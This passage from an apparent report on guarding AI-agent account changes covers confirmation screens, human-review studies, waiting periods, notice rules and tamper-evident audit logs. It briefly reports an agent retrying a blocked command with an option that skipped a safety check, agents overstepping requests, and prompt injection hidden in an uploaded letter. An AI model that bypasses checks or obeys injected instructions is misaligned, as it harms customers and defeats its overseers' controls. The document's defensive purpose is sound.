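> If Catherine dies before you, the $250,000 will go to your estate and not to Daniel and Ruth. Your policy ending 2093 will stay as it is. You can change your beneficiaries again, but nobody can correct them after your death.
>
> **[Make this change]  [Something is wrong]**

The agent has made the same mistake, but the owner now has a fair chance of noticing it. Ordinary code can produce the whole message by comparing the two lists and filling in prepared sentences.

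The second button should stop the change at once, without a form to fill in. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI's readings of company reports. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the other half's. However, a missed error harms a beneficiary far more than an unnecessary second look does.

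In the same experiment, workers spotted 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They spotted only 31 percent of the errors they could find only by applying a rule, even though every screen listed the rules at the bottom. Customers know their own address and family better than these workers knew the emissions data, so they may do better with names and numbers, but they are unlikely to do better with pension law. A line on the screen about a spouse's consent is therefore a poor substitute for code that blocks the change until the consent arrives.

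A phone call has no screen, so the company can send the same message to the customer's app or have the system, not the model, read the held values aloud digit by digit.

### How well people review machine proposals

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much and to discount evidence that the systems are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Published figures range from a few percent to more than 80 percent, partly because the studies measure different things.

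The worst result comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier post. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

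Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own at stake and were halfway through another task. A bank customer who sees one confirmation a year for their own pension has more reason to read it. An employee who approves address changes all day is more like the testers. For staff, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is probably the most relevant part of the study, even if the percentages would be different.

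*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited 113 people who do not work in software, which makes them a closer match for customers. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, bookings and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the person's assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested ones, about 40 percent.

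Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share falls to about 32 percent. The money and accounts were also imaginary. Still, these people were looking only at what the assistant was about to do, and the screen described each action in plain words. A company that expects customers to catch nearly every unwanted change is probably too optimistic.

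Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) puts the rate of following wrong AI advice at 9.0 percent for the general public and 3.9 percent for cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

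These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the AI was right in many of the 560 pathology assessments, whereas every tester's swapped command was dangerous. The experts also formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, while someone approving a request sees the AI's proposal first. A company could follow the experts' procedure by having the employee read the customer's message and write down the change it calls for before seeing the agent's version.

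Reviewers' expertise and personal stakes also seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers or tasks unlike the participants' own jobs. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This favours trained fraud staff over a general pool of reviewers, but the experts in these studies were not approving hundreds of nearly identical requests a day. None of the studies tested people confirming account changes, so a company will have to measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong changes.

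An automated checker could do part of this work, but the 89 percent figure for Anthropic's checker does not apply to fraud. That checker tests whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a thief's request passes because the agent is doing what the thief asked. The checker is better suited to catching the agent's own mistakes. For example, it treats "can we fix this?" as a question and not an order, which would help the divorcing woman who asks whether she can take her husband off her policy. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but accepted a vague or earlier approval as consent to the specific action. Asking the person to confirm the exact values avoids that error.

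### How much staff time each stopped fraud takes

Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes, 20 of them fraudulent, and an employee spends two minutes reviewing each change. The reviews take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. If employees catch 60 percent of the frauds, they stop 12, which is about 28 hours of review per fraud stopped.

Now suppose the company reviews only the riskiest tenth of changes, such as payout changes made soon after the account gets a new phone number, and these 1,000 changes contain 15 of the 20 frauds. All the inputs are illustrative except the 13.6 percent in the last row, which is the rate among Anthropic's testers.

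| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff time | 333 hours | 33 hours |
| Frauds among the reviewed changes | 20 | 15 |
| Frauds stopped at a 60% catch rate | 12 | 9 |
| Frauds that succeed | 8 | 11 |
| **Staff hours per fraud stopped** | **28** | **3.7** |
| Staff hours per fraud stopped at a 13.6% catch rate | 123 | 16 |

The time saved comes entirely from the ranking. If the company picked 1,000 changes at random, about two would be fraudulent, and each fraud stopped would again take 28 hours.

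Whether the other 9,000 changes are worth reviewing depends on how attentive the reviewers are. Checking them takes 300 hours and stops three more frauds. At $40 an hour, that is $4,000 per fraud, less than the $7,000 a company would lose on the average fraud assumed earlier, after recoveries. If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of frauds, the cost rises to about $17,600 per fraud, more than the loss it prevents. The calculation also leaves out the harm to honest customers. If reviewers wrongly refuse one change in 100, they turn away about 90 honest people to stop those three frauds.

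Ranking changes by risk may also help reviewers stay attentive. An employee who reviews every change at two minutes each gets through 240 in an eight-hour day and sees a fraudulent one about once every two days. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth at the same pace, the employee would see three or four a day. The company could also allow ten minutes for each of these riskier changes and still use only half the hours of a full review.

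### The cost of needless confirmation

In Yan's experiment, people spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. This is trivial for one customer. The larger problem is that people who must approve too much look for ways to avoid it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking. Bank customers can't switch off confirmation requests, but employees with a long queue may use a "select all" button to approve them in bulk.

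Frequent confirmation requests also help criminals. A customer who presses "confirm" in the bank's app every week for minor changes is more likely to press it when a fraudster on the phone says doing so will cancel a suspicious payment. For the same reason, an agent should not ask "are you sure?" in the chat just before the system displays its own confirmation.

Asking less often is not enough, however. Yan let another group of 35 people set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 requests for approval each instead of 18, yet they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had postponed most decisions. Yan cautions that the groups did not see the same set of requests, and that part of this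 group joined after random assignment had ended. The result is still a reason not to assume that letting customers set their own limits protects them. People in all the groups reported feeling in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they want a different one, so the difference may not be due to attention alone. But it suggests that people engage more when asked about the result they want, as in the good beneficiary message, than when asked about one technical step.

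### Official guidance on approval points

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more specific than the FSB and FINRA about which actions need a person. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January, is guidance and not law. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" and gives four kinds of example:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
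- irreversible actions, such as making payments or sending communications
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its task
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

A new payout account fits the first description. A new postal address probably does too, although IMDA does not say which data it considers sensitive. IMDA also describes several levels of human involvement. At one level, the agent needs approval before it writes to any database, and at another it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. The framework therefore supports asking a person to confirm a change to payout details, but it does not settle whether a change to a magazine delivery address needs confirmation too.

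IMDA asks for short, clear approval requests instead of long logs. In version 1.5, published in May, IMDA added that the request should make the risk plain, perhaps with a confidence score. A company should be careful with these scores, because an employee who reads "98% confident" may stop checking the change.

The May version also suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that employees have an incentive to approve if only a rejection needs a written reason, so the company should require a reason for both decisions, or only for approval.

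IMDA recommends detecting careless approval by tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. The rejection rate is little help when fraud is rare. In the example above, an employee who catches every fraud approves 99.8 percent of the changes, compared with 100 percent for one who catches none. Inserting fake bad requests, as Hsu and colleagues propose, shows careless approval much more clearly. Response times are also more useful than the rejection rate, since nobody can compare two beneficiary lists in one second.

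### When no reviewer is available

Customers make requests at night, when the staff who could approve them may be unavailable. IMDA's May version recommends that the system deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something that the company's approval policies don't cover. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes the same rule in a design for agent software, where a request is denied if a person does not answer it in time. Claude Code's automated checker hands over to a person after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program stops if nobody is available.

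When an account change is refused, the request should stay open for an employee to review. The code keeps the old value and queues the request, and the agent tells the customer that the change is pending and when someone will look at it. If the customer's confirmation has expired or the record has changed by then, the employee has to ask the customer again before approving the change.

The agent can still take protective steps that need no approval. If a customer reports at night that someone has stolen her phone, the agent can lock her cards and ask the system to stop sending codes to that number. She can't switch to a new number until an employee confirms the change. A thief who makes the same report gains nothing and only inconveniences the owner, and the bank can reverse both steps in the morning.

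Approval must not become automatic when the queue gets too long, because thieves would learn to apply at night or flood the queue with false requests. The company also needs to stop the agent from bypassing the approval. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Similarly, an agent that cannot get approval for a new payout account might try to add the same account as a payee. The code can prevent this by attaching the pending request to the customer's record, so that every tool that could send money to that account has to wait for the same decision.

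## Notifying the old address and delaying what follows

A thief can pass an identity check and then confirm a false address, so a company also needs a defence that works after the change. The company can save the new address at once, notify the owner through a contact detail that the requester has not just changed, and block payouts and new cards until the owner has had time to object. The block stops a thief from having anything valuable sent to the false address in the meantime. Customers who have moved still get their post at the new home immediately, and most never notice the block.

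### The US rule for card issuers

US card issuers have had to take a similar approach since November 1, 2008, the compliance date that six federal agencies set in the Federal Register. The Federal Trade Commission's version is 16 CFR 681.2, which is in the eCFR's *Identity Theft Rules*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It works as follows:

1. The issuer receives notice that a cardholder's address has changed. It may update the record immediately.
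2. Someone asks for an additional or replacement card on the same account. If the request comes within a short period after the notice, which must cover at least the first 30 days, the issuer may not send the card yet.
3. The issuer notifies the cardholder of the request, either at the former address or by another means they had already agreed to use. It also provides a reasonable way to report a wrong address change promptly. Alternatively, the issuer can check the address by another method from its written identity-theft programme.
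4. The issuer sends the card.

An issuer can also do the check in step 3 as soon as the address changes, before anyone asks for a card. Any notice has to be clear, conspicuous and separate from the issuer's regular correspondence.

The rule has gaps that a company can close for itself. It sets no minimum time between the notice and the card, so an issuer might post both on the same day. The "agreed means" may be an email inbox that the thief already reads. The rule also applies only when someone requests a card, so by its wording it does not cover an automatic renewal card like the one in the earlier example. A company can cover renewals by applying the block to every card it posts.

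The same regulations list warning signs that firms may build into their programmes. One is a request for a card, a cell phone or an additional authorized user shortly after an address change. Another is post that keeps coming back as undeliverable while transactions on the account continue.

### Rules for brokers and phone companies

SEC Rule 17a-3 governs the records US brokerage firms keep. Under paragraph (a)(17), reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026), a firm that updates a customer's name or address must have a record that it sent notice of the change to the old address, or to each joint owner. It must also notify any person at the firm who is responsible for the account. The deadline is the 30th day after the firm learned of the change. The rule does not block payouts, so a firm could send the notice weeks after a thief had emptied the account and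 still comply.

The SEC originally proposed sending the notice to both the old and new addresses. According to FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80*, the SEC dropped the new address after commenters argued that prudent firms notify only the old one, to keep account information from being misdirected.

Rule 3110(c), in FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, covers how firms inspect their offices. If an office handles changes to customer account information, the firm's procedures must include customer confirmation, notification or follow-up that the firm can document "for each change processed". A similar requirement applies when money goes to a third party or to somewhere other than the customer's main home, such as a post office box.

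The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, has stricter notice requirements. The eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* (47 CFR 64.2010(f)) requires a carrier to notify the customer immediately when someone creates or changes a password, a back-up security answer, an online account or an address of record. The carrier may leave a voicemail or send a text to the number it provides service for, or write to the address of record. It must not send the notice to the new details or reveal them.

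A postal or email address becomes an "address of record" only after it has been on the account for at least 30 days. If a thief added an email address last week, the carrier cannot use that address to give notice of a password change today.

A text to the old number does not help after a SIM swap. The FCC adopted an order requiring carriers to notify customers immediately of any request to change a SIM or move a number to another carrier (Federal Register, 2023). In June 2026, however, the published regulations still had blank paragraphs where the SIM notice rules would go, and carriers did not yet have to comply with the rest of the SIM section.

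These rules place the duty on the company, so it applies whether an employee, a web form or an AI agent makes the change, even though regulators did not write any of the rules for AI agents.

| Rule | What a company needs to build around its agent |
|---|---|
| 16 CFR 681.2 (card issuers) | The card tool looks up the latest address change, whichever route it came through, and holds the card if the change is less than 30 days old |
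| SEC Rule 17a-3(a)(17) | The system keeps the old address after the edit, posts the notice there and records the date |
| FINRA Rule 3110(c) | Every edit produces a notice or confirmation with proof; the agent's own claim in the chat that it told the customer is not enough |
| 47 CFR 64.2010(f) (phone companies) | The code sends the notice as part of the edit, from a fixed template, because a model writing its own message might include the new address |

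### A timeline of one attempted theft

Suppose Margaret Osei has $80,000 in a pension. A thief with her password persuades the pension scheme's AI agent to change her postal address, then asks for the whole balance by cheque. If the scheme uses a waiting period, it blocks payouts for ten days after an address change. If it gives notice, it texts her existing phone number and posts a letter to her old address. She thinks the text is a scam and ignores it.

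| Day | Wait without notice | Notice without a wait | Notice and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent changes the address, and the scheme confirms this only to the new address | The agent changes the address, and the scheme sends the text and the letter | The agent changes the address, and the scheme sends the text and the letter |
| 2 | The thief asks for the cheque, and the scheme holds it | The thief asks for the cheque, and the scheme posts it | The thief asks for the cheque, and the scheme holds it |
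| 4 | Osei knows nothing | The thief pays in the cheque as the letter reaches Osei's home | The letter reaches Osei's home |
| 5 | Osei knows nothing | Osei reads the letter and calls, perhaps too late to stop the cheque | Osei reads the letter and calls, and the scheme cancels the request |
| 11 | The wait ends, and the scheme posts the cheque | | |
| 13 | The thief pays in the cheque | | |
| 90 | Osei wonders why her quarterly statement has not come | | |
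| **Loss** | **$80,000** | **Up to $80,000** | **$0** |

Without notice to the old address, the wait only delays the theft by nine days. The scheme's fraud staff could investigate during that time, but they would need some other reason to suspect this request.

The average loss from an attempt like this is L × (1 − q), where L is the amount the thief asks for and q is the chance that the owner reads the notice and objects before the wait ends. Without notice, q stays near zero however long the wait is.

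When the company notifies the old address, a longer wait reduces losses, but each extra day helps less. Suppose q, the chance that the notice stops the fraud in time, is 50 percent after 12 hours, 80 percent after three days and 90 percent after ten days. The average loss on $80,000 is then $40,000, $16,000 or $8,000, so extending the wait from three days to ten saves $8,000 per attempt. If one address change in 5,000 is fraudulent, that saves $1.60 per change. Most people who move house do not ask for a payout the same week. If one in 20 does, the extra week is worthwhile as long as it costs each of them less than $32 on average. These inputs are illustrative, and a company can estimate q by recording how quickly customers respond to its notices.

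### Which contacts to notify, and what to write

A thief may change several details in turn, as in the Disberry case. If the thief replaces the email address on Monday and the phone number on Thursday, a notice sent on Friday to "the contact details on file" reaches only the thief. The company should therefore send each notice to every phone number, email address and postal address that was on file about 60 days earlier. It should also restart the wait after each change.

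The owner has to be able to act on the notice even if the thief has changed the password. For example:

> Someone changed the postal address on your pension ending 4471 on March 2. We will not pay out any money before March 12. If this was not you, call the number on your annual statement at any hour. You do not need to log in.

The message contains no link, because criminals send fake warnings with links to fake websites. Singapore's banks agreed to remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *MAS and ABS Announce Measures to Bolster the Security of Digital Banking* (2022). The banks later added a "kill switch" that lets customers suspend their own accounts, according to The Beat Asia's *MAS, ABS Roll Out More Security Measures for Digital Banking*.

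Blocking a payout should require little proof of identity, since the company can easily resume it. Lifting the block early should require much more proof. The agent can have a tool to start a block but should not have one to lift it.

### How long companies make customers wait

In late 2021 and early 2022, hundreds of OCBC Bank customers in Singapore lost S$13.7 million to phishing. In response, the country's banks agreed with the Monetary Authority of Singapore in January 2022 to send a notice to the existing phone number or email address whenever someone asked to change either, add a cooling-off period for changes to key contact details, and wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, which customers use to approve transactions on their phone.

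| Company or group | Wait | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| DBS, Singapore's largest bank | 12 hours | New payees, higher transfer limits and new contact details |
| Singapore's major retail banks | 24 hours | Digital transfers that would take more than half the balance out of an account within a day |
| Abbott Laboratories' retirement plan | 7 days | Payouts to a new bank account |
| Colgate-Palmolive's retirement plan, as alleged | 14 days | Payouts after an address change |

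DBS introduced a 12-hour wait for new payees in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*, and sends alerts to the customer's registered contact details during the wait. OCBC has had similar waits since 2022. Some Indian banks cap payments to new payees instead of blocking them completely, so a customer can pay a new payee soon after adding it, but only up to a low limit for the first day or so.

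Retirement plans can use much longer waits because few people need their pension within a week, whereas people who add a payee usually want to pay them soon. Plans that send notices by post also need longer waits, because a 12-hour wait is useless if the only notice is a letter that takes three days to arrive.

DBS delays changes to contact details, so the old phone number keeps working during the wait. This protects an owner who still has the phone, but not one whose phone was stolen. A company could instead save the new number at once for ordinary calls, but refuse to use it for password resets or payout approvals until the wait is over. For a postal address, it makes more sense to save the change at once and block only cards and payouts, because an honest customer's letters would otherwise go to the old address.

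### Do waits reduce losses?

The published figures suggest that banks' measures prevent some losses, but they do not isolate the effect of waiting. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) credits the major retail banks' security measures with averting S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. That figure covers all their measures together and predates the industry-wide 24-hour hold.

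Two joint operations by Singapore's police and banks give some support for contacting customers quickly, though the messages warned people about scams, not about changes to their accounts. In one, the police and banks sent more than 3,300 texts to over 2,700 likely victims and averted more than S$46 million in potential losses, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports a two-month operation that reached over 15,000 customers and prevented losses of more than S$35 million. That is about S$17,000 per customer in the first and S$2,300 in the second, so the estimated benefit of an alert seems to depend heavily on who receives it or how the police calculate it.

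Phishing losses in Singapore rose from S$13 million in the first half of 2024 to S$30.4 million in the first half of 2025, about three years after OCBC introduced its waits. This rise is not good evidence that waits fail, because most of the cases involved card purchases, which a wait for new payees does not affect.

A delay also gives less protection when the account owner makes the change. Victims authorized the payment themselves in 81.8 percent of Singapore's scam cases in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *DBS bank introduces new scam prevention measures*. *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, puts the share above 80 percent in the first half of 2026. These victims learn nothing new from a notice, but a day's delay may give them time to realize that someone is deceiving them. The Association of Banks in Singapore calls this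 a "cognitive break".

Yin Juon Qiang, head of investigations and fraud advisory at DBS, says that broad controls work against thieves who break into accounts but affect all customers, and that over 99.9 percent of transactions are legitimate. If the same share applied to new payees, a delay would hold up about 1,000 honest customers for every fraud attempt.

### When the old address is dangerous

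A notice to the old address can put a customer in danger if she has just left a violent partner who still lives there. Even if the notice leaves out the new address, he learns from it that she has moved and which company knows where she went.

Since July 2024, the FCC's rule has exempted carriers from sending the usual notice when a survivor of abuse separates her phone line from a shared account under the Safe Connections Act, a 2022 US law. In the order that created the exemption, the FCC notes that leaving a shared plan can be difficult when the abuser controls it. Boost Mobile's *Safe Connections Act Public Notice* explains that adult survivors can separate their lines secretly, and asks for an email address unconnected with the abuser. The survivor also has to document the abuse, and the carrier accepts this proof in place of the notice. AT&T's *Understanding the SCA* (2024) lists acceptable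 evidence, such as a signed affidavit from a doctor or social worker, a police report or a protective order.

A bank or pension scheme can make a similar exception. Before saving a new address, the agent tells every customer where the notice will go and asks whether that is safe. If it isn't, the agent holds both the notice and the change, and passes the request to a trained employee without asking for the reason in the chat. The employee checks the customer's identity more strictly than usual, for example with a passport and a live photo, and agrees on a contact detail that only the customer can access. The block on large payouts stays in place, so a thief who claims that the old address is unsafe faces a stricter check and still has to wait.

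The SEC rule's notice requirement has no such exception. A brokerage firm must send a notice to the old address or to each joint owner, and either could reach the abuser, so the firm needs legal advice before it withholds one.

An abuser who does receive a notice may call and claim that the change was fraudulent. An objection should therefore stop money from leaving the account and bring in an employee, but it should not automatically restore the old address, because the survivor's next bank card could then go to the home she fled.

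### When the customer needs money urgently

A delay can harm someone who has just moved and needs money for a deposit or a funeral. A company can reduce this harm by blocking only what depends on the new details. For example, a pensioner's monthly payment can continue to its usual bank account even if the postal address changed yesterday. Singapore's 24-hour hold similarly exempts standing instructions, recurring direct debits and payments to recognized billing organizations, and it applies only to accounts with at least S$50,000.

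Allowing small withdrawals also helps. If the company permits up to $1,000 in total during a ten-day block, an honest customer can still pay for a hotel and food, and a thief can take at most $1,000.

For larger sums, Singapore's banks let customers verify an urgent transaction at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank. A company that copies this must make sure the check does not rely on the new phone number. A fraudster coaching the real owner will tell them to say the payment is urgent, so the employee should ask who suggested the payment and call back later, when the fraudster may no longer be on the line.

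### When the old contact details no longer work

A notice sent to a closed inbox or a demolished house gives the owner no chance to object. The FCC addresses this problem in its rules for notices that ask phone customers whether a carrier may use their data for marketing. If an email comes back as undeliverable, the carrier must send the notice in another form before it can treat the customer as notified. The waiting period starts on the third day after mailing for a posted notice, and on the day of sending for an email. A company can apply both rules to account changes, so that the wait begins only when the owner could plausibly have received the notice.

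Some failures are harder to detect, such as when a phone company has given the customer's old number to a stranger who ignores the text. The company that holds the account should therefore use at least two kinds of contact and keep the customer's name, balance and new address out of the message. If every notice bounces, the wait offers almost no protection, so an employee should check the owner's identity again before releasing any money.

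## Recording changes and undoing wrong ones

When an owner objects to a change, the company has to find out what happened and repair the damage. How well it can do this depends on what it recorded when it made the change.

Suppose Tom Avery, a bank customer who lives at 8 Orchard Road, is staying in a holiday flat. On Tuesday, March 3, he writes to the bank's agent, "I'm at 15 Mill Lane until Thursday. Can you send my tax certificate there?" The agent proposes replacing his permanent address with the flat's. Tom thinks the confirmation screen is about the certificate, so he presses "Make this change". He ignores the bank's notice for the same reason. The certificate reaches him on Thursday.

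The bank blocks only cards that customers request, so on day 3 it posts his renewal card to Mill Lane. On day 8, he switches to a new phone number and approves the change with his passkey. On day 20, he calls to ask why his new card has not come.

### What to record about each change

The bank's entry for day 0 could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | System that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change number | AC-0417 | Audit log |
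| Requester | Tom Avery, customer 558201, account owner | Login system |
| Identity check | Passkey, passed at 10:01 | Identity system |
| Instruction source | Message 6 in chat 8821: "I'm at 15 Mill Lane until Thursday. Can you send my tax certificate there?" | Chat system |
| Agent and versions | Servicing agent 4.2, model release 11, instructions 31, address tool 7 | Agent software |
| Proposed action | Replace postal address with 15 Mill Lane | Code that receives the tool call |
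| Policy rule | Address rule 3, version 12: customer confirmation required | Permission code |
| Confirmation | Screen displayed both addresses; customer pressed "Make this change" at 10:03 | App |
| Old value | 8 Orchard Road | Customer database |
| New value | 15 Mill Lane | Customer database |
| Time saved | March 3, 10:03:41 | Customer database |
| Systems updated | Cards: updated. Statements: updated. Tax letters: no reply at first, confirmed at 10:09 | Each receiving system |
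| Notices | Text to the existing phone number; letter to 8 Orchard Road | Notice system |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents in general. It has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the action that ran, its effects, the information the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The record lists the proposed action separately from the one that ran because the two can differ.

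The source of an instruction matters because an agent reads more than the customer's messages. A customer may upload a letter that contains hidden instructions to replace the payout account, a trick known as prompt injection. If the log entry lists the letter as the source, an investigator can find every other conversation in which an agent read the same text.

If a tool update introduces a fault that repeats, version numbers help the bank find the affected changes. For example, if an update to the address tool swapped two parts of the address, the bank can list every change that version made and correct them together. The record needs a separate field for the version number, because a free-text search returns too many irrelevant entries. In a test on simulated incidents, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for decisions made by a particular safety check. Searching structured fields returned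 only relevant entries, while about one in 77 results from a text search was relevant.

The entry also needs the full old and new values. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agents include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. If the entry contained only "postal address updated", the bank could not tell from it where Tom's card went.

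A tool call can also time out after the receiving system has made the change. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the general point that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. The log should therefore record the outcome as "unknown" until the code has read the record again. Repeating an address change does no harm, but repeating a payout could send the money twice.

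### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asks the agent on day 20 why it changed Tom's address, it may give the plausible answer that Tom asked for an update, but his original message shows this is wrong. A language model generates such an answer from the text in its context, as it does any other output. It cannot look up the computation that led to the tool call, and by day 20 the bank may be running a different model.

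Some models also write out reasoning before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this out of their record because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide what to check. For example, if the agent mentions a document, the investigator can check whether the agent had opened it.

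The agent's own log has a similar weakness. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The click shows that someone used an employee's account to press a button, but not that the firm's rules permitted the email.

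For the same reason, the bank should take the result of Tom's identity check from the identity system and his confirmation from the app. If either record is missing, the bank should not assume that that step took place. Zhao calls a claim undecidable when the records needed to settle it no longer exist.

A log can also omit changes even when every entry in it is accurate. Metere proposes testing for this by checking that the effects of an agent's work match the approved and completed actions in the log one to one. A bank can run a nightly program that compares the log with the database's own list of changed addresses. If an address changed without a log entry, some route bypasses the log. If the log records a change that isn't in the database's list, a customer may have been told "done" when nothing had happened.

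### How a tamper-evident log works

An employee who wants to hide the bank's mistake might edit Tom's message in the log to read "I've moved to 15 Mill Lane". A tamper-evident log makes this edit detectable but does not prevent it.

The log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

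fingerprint 417 = hash(entry 417 + fingerprint 416)

If the employee edits entry 417, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 418. The employee could hide the edit by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the bank also needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the employee's control, such as an external auditor. Changing any entry made before the auditor's latest fingerprint will then produce a mismatch. Newer entries lack this protection until the bank sends the next fingerprint.

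In tests on simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms. The mathematics would predict this, so the tests are more useful for measuring overhead. The system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes to each event. At 2,000 account changes a day, that is about 370 megabytes a year, so overhead is a poor reason not to keep such a log.

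The system also arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, so an auditor can check one entry without seeing the others. For a day with 2,000 changes, the auditor needs about 11 fingerprints instead of 2,000.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a public blockchain, but they accept that write-once storage and a chain of fingerprints are enough for an internal audit. A blockchain is more useful when two organizations are in dispute and have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an outside copy matters in any form because, when a company runs the log alone, others still have to trust the company. A receipt that Tom can save is also an outside copy, though only of his own change.

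These methods do not guarantee that an entry is true. Someone who takes control of the computer that writes the log can add false entries from then on, and fingerprints do not reveal a change that nobody logged.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

The company has to keep old addresses in the audit trail so that it can restore them, but this creates a history of where each customer has lived. If a customer is hiding from a violent partner, an employee's careless search could reveal her new home. The company should restrict who can read the entries and record each time someone does.

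The log can also leave out anything not needed as evidence. It should record the method and result of an identity check, but not the one-time code, the passport photo or the answers to security questions. It should include the part of the chat that led to the change, but not an unrelated remark about the customer's health.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's contents with a separate key and store the encrypted contents apart from the chain of fingerprints. An auditor investigating three changes can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. Because the contents are stored separately, a company can delete an old entry's contents, or every copy of its key, and still verify the rest of the chain. However, an address is short enough to guess, so someone with a list of local addresses could hash each one and look for a matching fingerprint. To prevent this, the company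 can add a long random value to the contents before hashing them, then delete that value along with the contents.

Data protection law in the EU and UK requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Other rules set minimum retention periods. For example, SEC rules require US brokerage firms to keep a customer's replaced account information for at least six years after the information was updated or the account was closed, whichever comes first. A single retention period for the whole log would therefore be too long for some entries and too short for others. A request to move a magazine subscription may be useless after a year, but the only evidence that someone was named as a beneficiary may matter in 40 years.

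The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list includes credit scoring and life insurance pricing, so an agent that only updates addresses is probably not covered by it. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

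### Saved values and delayed changes

The simplest way to undo a change is to write back the old value. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes this as one of four principles for building agents, called "Reversible Execution". The code that carries out tool calls saves a copy of any data before overwriting or deleting it, and the user can later restore that copy with a command. The agent cannot alter the saved copies.

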